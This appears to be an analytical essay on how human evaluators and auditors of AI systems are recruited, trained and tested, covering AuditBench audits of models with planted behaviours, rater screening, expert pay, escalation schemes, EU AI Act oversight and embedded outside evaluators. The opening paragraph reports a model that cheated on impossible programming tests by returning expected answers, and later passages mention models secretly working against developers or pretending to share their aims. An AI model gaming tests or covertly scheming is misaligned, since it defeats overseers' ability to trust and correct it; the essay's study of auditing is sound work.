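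The investigator sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Another model became more excitable as conversations continued. Summaries of test conversations described this behaviour directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

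An experienced programmer might have suspected the cheating at once, since programmers know this shortcut. So domain expertise could help auditors form hypotheses, even when the features are unfamiliar. Nobody has tested this on the AuditBench models. Haiku 4.5 is a weak stand-in for a human expert, and it was also one of Anthropic's smaller models. More capable ones might use the same tools better.

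### Recent studies of people and explanations

Most other recent studies with human participants compare explanations or tools rather than the people who use them. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) tested a tool for exploring how a language model works, but collected only participants' opinions after short sessions. People can find a tool clear and helpful without becoming better at detecting faults.

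*PatchLens* (2026) describes a comparison of two interactive tools that teach non-experts how language models produce text. Participants take a knowledge test and estimate how well they understand the subject, so that researchers can detect overconfidence. They take the test only after using the tool, partly to avoid hinting at what they should learn. Without an earlier test, the study can compare the tools but can't measure how much any one person learned.

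Other researchers have people check a model's written reasoning, which requires no knowledge of activations. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), participants work through one example, then check and correct answers to four mathematical word problems. One group sees reasoning written with users in mind, and the other sees the model's standard reasoning. This comparison can show which format helps people more, but not whether a mathematics teacher would catch more errors than a newcomer. Four short problems are also too few to identify the best checkers.

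### When an AI system proposes the finding

If AI investigators do the searching, people still have to decide which findings to believe. Sheshadri and colleagues consider it easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis, but much harder to think of the right one. If they are right, newcomers could check findings that they would never have thought of.

However, an investigator that makes ten guesses about one planted behaviour produces many wrong findings. With the most successful tool, 100 runs would produce 1,000 guesses, of which about 58 would be right if no run contained more than one correct guess. A reviewer who accepted 90% of the right guesses and rejected 90% of the wrong ones would accept about 52 correct findings and 94 false ones, so almost two thirds of her accepted findings would be false. If she rejected 99% of the wrong guesses, she would accept only about 9 false findings,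 and 85% of her accepted findings would be correct.

A reviewer in this position therefore needs to be very good at rejecting plausible but false findings. Confirmation bias may make this harder than it looks. But employers can train reviewers to do this using models with planted behaviours, which provide as many true and false findings as the training requires.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) gave people a narrower task. An automated method proposed objectives that might explain how training had changed a model. Fifteen crowd workers then scored how well responses fitted an objective, using a description of the objective, a scoring guide and examples. Across 400 judgements, the correlation between their scores and an AI model's was 0.497.

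The workers could apply the proposed objectives to some extent, but a correlation of about 0.5 leaves a lot of disagreement. There was no ground truth, so the disagreement could have come from unclear descriptions, careless workers or errors by the AI model. The workers also judged only whether a response fitted the objective. Someone else would have to decide whether the objective explained the model's behaviour, whether another explanation fitted better, and whether the behaviour was dangerous. A newcomer with a good scoring guide might manage the workers' task, but the other decisions probably require more knowledge of the subject or the methods.

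### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare experts with selected newcomers on the same models, after the same number of hours of training. Suppose the subject is medicine, and some of the models recommend dangerous doses, but only for patients with kidney disease. The experiment could compare doctors, newcomers who did well on a short trainability test, and newcomers chosen at random. The random group would show whether the selection test was worth using. Researchers who specialise in AI internals could form a fourth group, because they are experts in the tools rather than in medicine.

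Everyone would get 20 hours of instruction and corrected practice, with regular tests to measure how fast they learned and whether they were still improving. Some models would have medical faults, some would have faults unrelated to medicine, and some would have no planted fault. AuditBench can't be used to measure how often auditors raise false alarms, because all its models have a hidden behaviour.

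Each participant would do some audits with ordinary chat and others with tools for reading the internals, in random order. This would separate the effect of the tools from differences between participants. Participants would search for the fault themselves in half of the audits and judge an AI investigator's findings in the other half.

For the final test, participants would get no further training and would move to models from another developer. AuditBench already includes versions of its models built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. But both sets have the same 14 behaviours, so participants could succeed by remembering the list. The final test would need new behaviours as well as a new model.

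Four participants, as in the grandmaster study, would be too few. Suppose each person audits 20 models in the final test, average accuracy is about 50%, and people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The experiment would then need about 35 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. If each audit took an hour, three groups would need about 4,200 hours, including training. This would be expensive, but a large AI developer or a government institute could afford it.

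The results could lead to different hiring decisions:

| Result on the second model | What an employer could do |
|---|---|
| Selected newcomers match the doctors on all faults | Hire by trainability and save the doctors' fees |
| Doctors do better, but only on medical faults | Use doctors for those and newcomers for the rest |
| Selected newcomers do no better than random ones | Drop the selection test and spend the money on training |
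| Every group does much worse than on the first model | Retrain and retest reviewers whenever the model changes |

Even a clear result might not apply to faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that make planted behaviours easier to find, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over to natural ones. The experimenters could include a few faults that developers found in real models and traced to their cause, such as Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian, which came from faulty training examples.

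## How are evaluators and auditors recruited, tested and organised?

Until someone runs that experiment, companies have to hire evaluators on weaker evidence. For ordinary rating work, they have mostly tested whether candidates agree with the company's own researchers. For specialist work, they rely more on qualifications and professional experience, and for audits, they rely more on the reputation of an outside organisation.

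### Screening raters for early chatbots

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, on human ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose the raters, contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several answers to the same request. The researchers did the same and checked how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive content. The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7, but used their own judgement to make the final choice.

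These tests mainly measured whether a candidate already shared the researchers' judgement. None compared candidates before and after a lesson, and none tested knowledge of a subject such as medicine. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, 17 had a degree but none had a doctorate.

A cutoff like this also lets through many people whose long-run rate of agreement with the researchers is below it, unless the test is long. Someone whose long-run rate is 70% has a 42% chance of reaching 75% on a 20-item test and a 16% chance on a 100-item test.

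Ouyang and colleagues also hired some raters without screening them. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters, so screening did not produce more consistent rankings. It may still have achieved its purpose, because OpenAI was screening mainly for sensitivity to offensive content, and raters who agree with each other can still be wrong.

OpenAI also changed the raters' instructions during the project. It told them to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Anyone who worked on both had to drop a rule they had spent months applying, and a screening test on the first day could not have prepared them for that.

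An earlier OpenAI project, *WebGPT* (2021), used a longer trial. Contractors compared answers from a model that searched the web, and each comparison took about ten minutes. Candidates first did a few hours of paid work, which the researchers checked by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every contractor. They agreed with the contractors 74% of the time, while the contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. An employer can learn more from a few hours of real work than from a short test, because they can see whether someone improves after a correction.

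Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, roughly a tenth each. One person's habits could therefore influence the model as much as those of a whole group of less active contractors.

### The market for specialists

Raters with a general education could judge most of what chatbots wrote in 2022. As models improved, developers began paying people who could find mistakes in legal memos or clinical advice. The business news site PYMNTS cites an October 2026 Bloomberg report that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for online research and data work. According to the same report, recruiters have advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

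Many of the published figures come from Mercor, an American company that supplies specialists to AI developers. The Swedish business site Dagens PS collected pay rates from Mercor's advertisements and its compilation of salary data.

| Work | Hourly pay | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Simple annotation | $12 to $25 | Mercor's salary compilation |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor's salary compilation |
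| Lawyers | $60 to $150 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Doctors | $110 to $250 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | Recruiters' advertisements, via Bloomberg |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | Recruiters' advertisements, via Bloomberg |

Advertised rates can be much higher than what people receive. Dagens PS mentions a company that promised Swedish-speaking annotators at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. Mercor's averages also differ by source. Its home page gave an average contracted rate of $90 an hour in November 2026, but Dagens PS found $111 on another Mercor page and quotes chief executive Brendan Foody's figure of about $125.

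The number of available experts is harder to estimate. Mercor advertises more than 5 million experts on its home page, but Foody has spoken of a network of over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers. The company also reports paying out more than $4 million a day. At $90 an hour, $4 million would pay about 5,600 people for an eight-hour day, so most of the 5 million are probably people who signed up but seldom work.

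Foody says that AI developers want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can provide. A recruiter has an interest in saying so, because the claim attracts applicants and justifies high fees. But the pay rates suggest that some specialists are scarce.

Mercor supplies both specialist and generalist evaluators. Its *Medical Expert* listing offered $130 to $180 an hour and required at least two years of clinical practice in the United States. Its *Expert Model Trainer* listing offered $50 to $140 an hour and accepted people from any field who could research well, analyse complex information and combine different sources. The midpoints of the two pay ranges differ by $60 an hour, or $10 for a ten-minute comparison. By the break-even rule, a doctor who is 10 percentage points more accurate than the generalist is the better choice when an error costs more than $100.

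According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, applicants to Mercor first have a video interview with an AI system, and a small percentage must share their screen to show their work. Contractors then install software that tracks their time and checks that they aren't using AI to write their critiques, as some have done. Licensed doctors could do this too, and an employer that pays a dermatologist $250 an hour for a chatbot's opinion doesn't get the expertise it paid for.

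Expertise can also lose its value quickly. Dagens PS describes how Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for the data company Surge AI, writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, then gives them to the latest ChatGPT and gets the answer half an hour later.

### What counts as an expert?

Employers often pay for expertise without defining it. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 publications on machine-learning systems and found that 51 gave no explicit criteria for the experts or non-experts they used. For 29 papers, the reviewers could not work out a definition even from the details of the study. The "experts in biology" in one paper were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

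Díaz and Smith searched only for papers with terms like "domain expert" in the title, so the proportion may differ in other papers. It could well be worse, because expertise was a central theme of the papers they found. If a paper doesn't define its experts, readers can't repeat the study with similar people or tell whether "experts agreed" refers to cardiologists or second-year students.

The papers that defined expertise usually defined it as education or a profession. That can exclude people who know the subject from experience. Díaz and Smith cite a 2019 study by Patton and colleagues in which social work students and members of the local community labelled tweets that might predict violence. The community members recognised references to gang conflicts that the students missed, even though the students had formal education and some training from community members.

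Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that domain knowledge, however acquired, is "necessary but not sufficient" for an evaluator. Most of them work at Forum AI, which uses panels of specialists to set standards for automated judges. They also look for what they call evaluative judgement, which includes separating evidence from interpretation and noticing when a plausible answer relies on a hidden assumption. They prefer people whose conclusions are regularly challenged at work, such as analysts and investigators.

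Goldfarb and colleagues have every candidate for a panel judge some cases that already have a score and some that are ambiguous. They want to see how thorough and disciplined the candidate's reasoning is, rather than whether the answers match their own. This is close to a test of judging skill among people who already have domain expertise, but they give no evidence that candidates who do well on it become more accurate evaluators.

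The researchers tried their method on AI answers to questions about the news. Senior specialists explained in interviews how they judged such answers, and a small team turned their explanations into written standards. Two other experts then used the standards to sort about 150 cited sources into types, such as scholarly or commercial. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83 for source type, 0.69 for whether a source was under state control, and 0.65 for the political lean of an answer, which was just below the target of 0.67. Because the two raters had to learn standards written by others, these figures reflect how well they learned the standards and how clear the standards were, as well as what the raters already knew.

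Goldfarb and colleagues also compared an automated judge built on the experts' standards with two that AI coding agents had designed on their own. The first judge agreed with the experts much more closely about which sources were bad, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other two scored 0.03 and 0.30. They conclude that model capability alone can't replace expert guidance. But the coding agents had never seen the experts' definition of a bad source, so a close match would have been surprising. A comparison with standards written by careful non-experts would show more clearly what the experts contributed.

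### A hiring process, step by step

Suppose a hospital is considering both nurses and people with no medical background to check whether an AI system's advice about heart drugs is safe.

The process begins with a work sample, in which each candidate judges 40 pieces of advice without preparation. A cardiac nurse gets 31 right and a proofreader gets 23. The scores mostly reflect what the two already know, so this step measures domain expertise and any judging skill that carries over from other work.

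The hospital then gives both of them a lesson with 50 corrected examples and tests them on 40 new pieces of advice. The nurse gets 33 right and the proofreader 31. He has gained 20 percentage points and she has gained 5, but this suggests only weakly that he is more trainable, because each gain has a standard error of about 10 points. The retest scores are more reliable, and they are nearly equal. Some of the new items should come from a different AI model, to show whether the lesson carries over to other models.

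Once hired, each person judges 200 pieces of advice a week, including 10 gold items that look like all the others. One week's gold items are too few to measure accuracy well. Someone who is right 85% of the time will miss one or two of the 10, and someone who has slipped to 70% will miss about three. After ten weeks, they will have missed about 15 and 30 out of 100, and the hospital can tell them apart. By then the scores also begin to show the highest accuracy each person can reach.

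Gold items work only where the hospital knows the answer. Suppose a printed guideline settles 80% of cases and the other 20% are matters of judgement, for instance because the patient has several illnesses at once. All the gold items then come from the first group. A reviewer who is right on 95% of the guideline cases and 60% of the judgement cases will score 95% on gold items, although her true accuracy is 88%. If the AI system gets better at routine advice and the hospital sends her more judgement cases, until they are half of her work, her accuracy falls to 77.5% while her gold score stays at 95%.

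If the hospital used one specialist's opinions as the answer key for the difficult cases, her mistakes would distort the scores. It could instead take advice that several specialists have approved and make one dose dangerous, although such planted errors may be easier to spot than the AI system's own.

Every few weeks the reviewers hold a calibration discussion, in which they compare verdicts on the same cases and explain their reasons. Goldfarb and colleagues use disagreements to find and rewrite unclear rules. The discussion also shows whether a reviewer's mistakes come from missing knowledge or from misunderstanding the rules, and whether the reviewer repeats a mistake after a colleague has explained it. To check that the discussion improves accuracy and not just agreement, the hospital records each reviewer's verdicts beforehand and tests the reviewers on new gold items afterwards.

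The hospital retests everyone when it installs a new version of the AI system, because the old warning signs may have disappeared. If it changes all the test items, it can't compare the new scores with the old ones, and if it changes none, the reviewers may remember the answers. Goldfarb and colleagues face the same problem when they test AI models, and aim to keep 65% of their questions and replace the rest.

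Difficult cases go to a cardiologist. The simplest way to identify them is to have two reviewers judge every case independently and pass on those where they disagree. If each reviewer is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 25.5% of the cases and agree on the other 74.5%, where 97% of their shared verdicts will be right. If the cardiologist is right on 90% of the cases she receives, the system will be right about 95% of the time, with her seeing only about a quarter of the cases.

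The cardiologist never sees the cases in which both reviewers make the same mistake. Suppose 10% of the advice fools both of them because their lesson left out a drug interaction, and each is still right 85% of the time overall. They now disagree on only 9% of the cases, and the system's accuracy falls to 89%. The cardiologist also has fewer cases to review, so the hospital might think the system was working well. To discover the problem, it would have to send her a random sample of the cases on which the reviewers agreed.

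### What the law asks of overseers

Few employers test people this thoroughly, and the law gives them little guidance. The European Union's AI Act regulates what it calls high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and medicine. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that these people can understand their limits, interpret their output, remember that they may trust them too much, and override or stop them. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

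The Act does not say how an employer should establish competence. A hospital could argue that a cardiologist is competent by profession, or that a trained newcomer is competent because of good test results. But the Act asks for both competence and training, which implies that a diploma may not be enough, since a cardiologist can know heart drugs well without knowing how the AI system fails.

These duties do not yet apply. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices.

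The two articles concern the people who oversee a system in daily use, not the auditors who examine its developer. A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and let people report misconduct. Clients can use a register to identify an auditor, but not to learn how often that auditor misses serious faults.

### What an auditor has to know

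*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) describes a made-up case that shows why auditors need several kinds of knowledge. An insurance company uses AI to set its prices, and customers complain about high quotes. An auditor submits test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town pay more. With access to the company's systems, she traces the higher prices to old data, from a time when many young drivers lived in those areas and had accidents. She needs statistics to design the test and some knowledge of insurance to see that the data no longer describes those areas. Farley and Lansang argue that governments should require such audits, set standards for the auditors and supervise them.

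*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal for auditing the companies with the most capable models. It argues that auditors need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and in other subjects for some parts of an audit, such as biology when the risk is a biological weapon. Few organisations have all of this expertise, so the paper suggests that a lead auditor hire specialists for the missing parts. The lead auditor would take responsibility for the conclusions, perhaps by signing them personally, which has improved results in financial auditing.

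This arrangement resembles the hospital's escalation of difficult cases and has a similar weakness. A lead auditor who knows nothing about biology may not realise that a question needs a biologist. She must either know enough about each subject to recognise the limits of her knowledge, or have a specialist look at every part of the audit at least briefly.

To ensure quality, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels and endorsements for particular subjects, run by people who already evaluate AI. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron accounting scandal. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and might check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

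Auditors who took the same accreditation course may miss the same problems, so the supervisory body could also test auditors on models with planted faults and publish how many each one found. That would give small organisations and newcomers a way to show their skill without already being well known.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 the two leading American developers began to admit outside evaluators to their offices. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions,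 and METR can object to those in public.

Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will send researchers who specialise in reading AI internals.

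Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen people with experience relevant to the task rather than promising beginners. Anthropic chose specialists in biological risk to work on biological weapons, and OpenAI chose people who specialise in the tools for studying the internals of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the first of Anthropic's four requirements for evaluators is advanced expertise, including an understanding of how an evaluation can go wrong, for instance because a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. A biologist or a lawyer would not normally know this, but could learn it.

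### Independence, secrecy and scarcity

The people who understand a developer's systems best have often worked there. They may still own shares in the company, which Brundage and colleagues point out can be hard to sell at short notice if the company isn't publicly traded. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. Such a rule would exclude recent employees of the developer, who probably know its safeguards best. People from outside the industry don't have these ties, which is a good reason to train some of them even if they take longer to become accurate.

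Money can compromise independence too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture directly for evaluations by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture already had a commercial partnership. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. A skilled auditor who needs the client's next contract may understate the faults they find, and no test of accuracy would detect this.

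Developers still decide who evaluates them. If a company can choose among ten equally competent auditors, it can pick the one least likely to cause trouble. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts to prevent this. They also favour a large pool of auditors, because a small group that audits everyone could make the same mistake everywhere. METR already has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so an error in its methods could affect the assessment of two of the most capable model families.

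Confidentiality makes it harder to use specialists. In the hospital, a reviewer who is unsure can ask a cardiologist. At Anthropic, according to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The team therefore needs to have nearly all the necessary knowledge itself, or get permission each time it wants to consult someone. Secrecy also makes it difficult to use real audits to train new auditors.

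OpenAI doesn't let Apollo publish what employees say in conversation unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under this rule, an evaluator who knows where to look for independent evidence is much more useful than one who is only good at interviews.

Embedded teams may also be too small. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He thinks six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell offers no data and his company sells security services, but six people probably cannot review everything that a developer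 with thousands of employees produces.

Evaluators on short assignments spend a larger share of their time learning the company's systems. If six people work for four months and each needs a month to learn the systems, 18 of their 24 months of work remain for evaluation, and the next team has to start again. Longer assignments would waste less time, but evaluators who stay for years may become friends with the people they assess. Rotating examiners, as is done in bank supervision, is one way to address this, but it requires more training.

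An AI audit also goes out of date faster than a bank inspection. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, its software or its users change. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion expire when any of those assumptions fails. Auditors' accreditation may also need to lapse after a major change in how models work, unless they pass a test on the new kind of model.

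### How nuclear inspectors learn their job

Other inspectorates have long combined the two ways of choosing people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, generally recruits inspectors with a scientific or technical degree and professional experience, often in the nuclear industry. They must still take an introductory course in safeguards, which includes practice at a nuclear facility, and can later take courses on particular types of plant.

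The course is necessary because running a reactor and inspecting one are different skills. An engineer knows how fuel moves through a plant when everyone is honest, but an inspector also has to know how someone could replace a fuel assembly with a dummy, which records they would have to change, and how to detect the swap by measuring radiation or checking a seal. An engineering background makes this easier to learn. Nuclear inspection is a good example of what Goldfarb and colleagues describe, where domain knowledge is necessary but not sufficient.

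The equivalent for audits of AI developers would be to hire biologists, security engineers and machine-learning researchers, then teach all of them how evaluations fail, how models can mislead a tester, and what tools for reading a model's internals can't show.

Nuclear inspectors have some advantages that AI auditors lack. They can count fuel assemblies and measure the uranium in a sample, so many of their questions have a definite answer. A course on reactors stays useful for decades because the physics doesn't change. Inspectors also work under treaties, whereas AI developers have given evaluators access voluntarily.

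Even under treaties, a country may object to particular IAEA inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said this removed about a third of its most experienced inspectors for the country. The agency could send others, but they would know less about Iran's enrichment plants. An AI developer that chooses its own evaluators has even more power over who examines it, and an auditing organisation that depends on a few outstanding specialists is easy to weaken. Training more people than an audit needs would be expensive, but refusing any one of them would then matter less.
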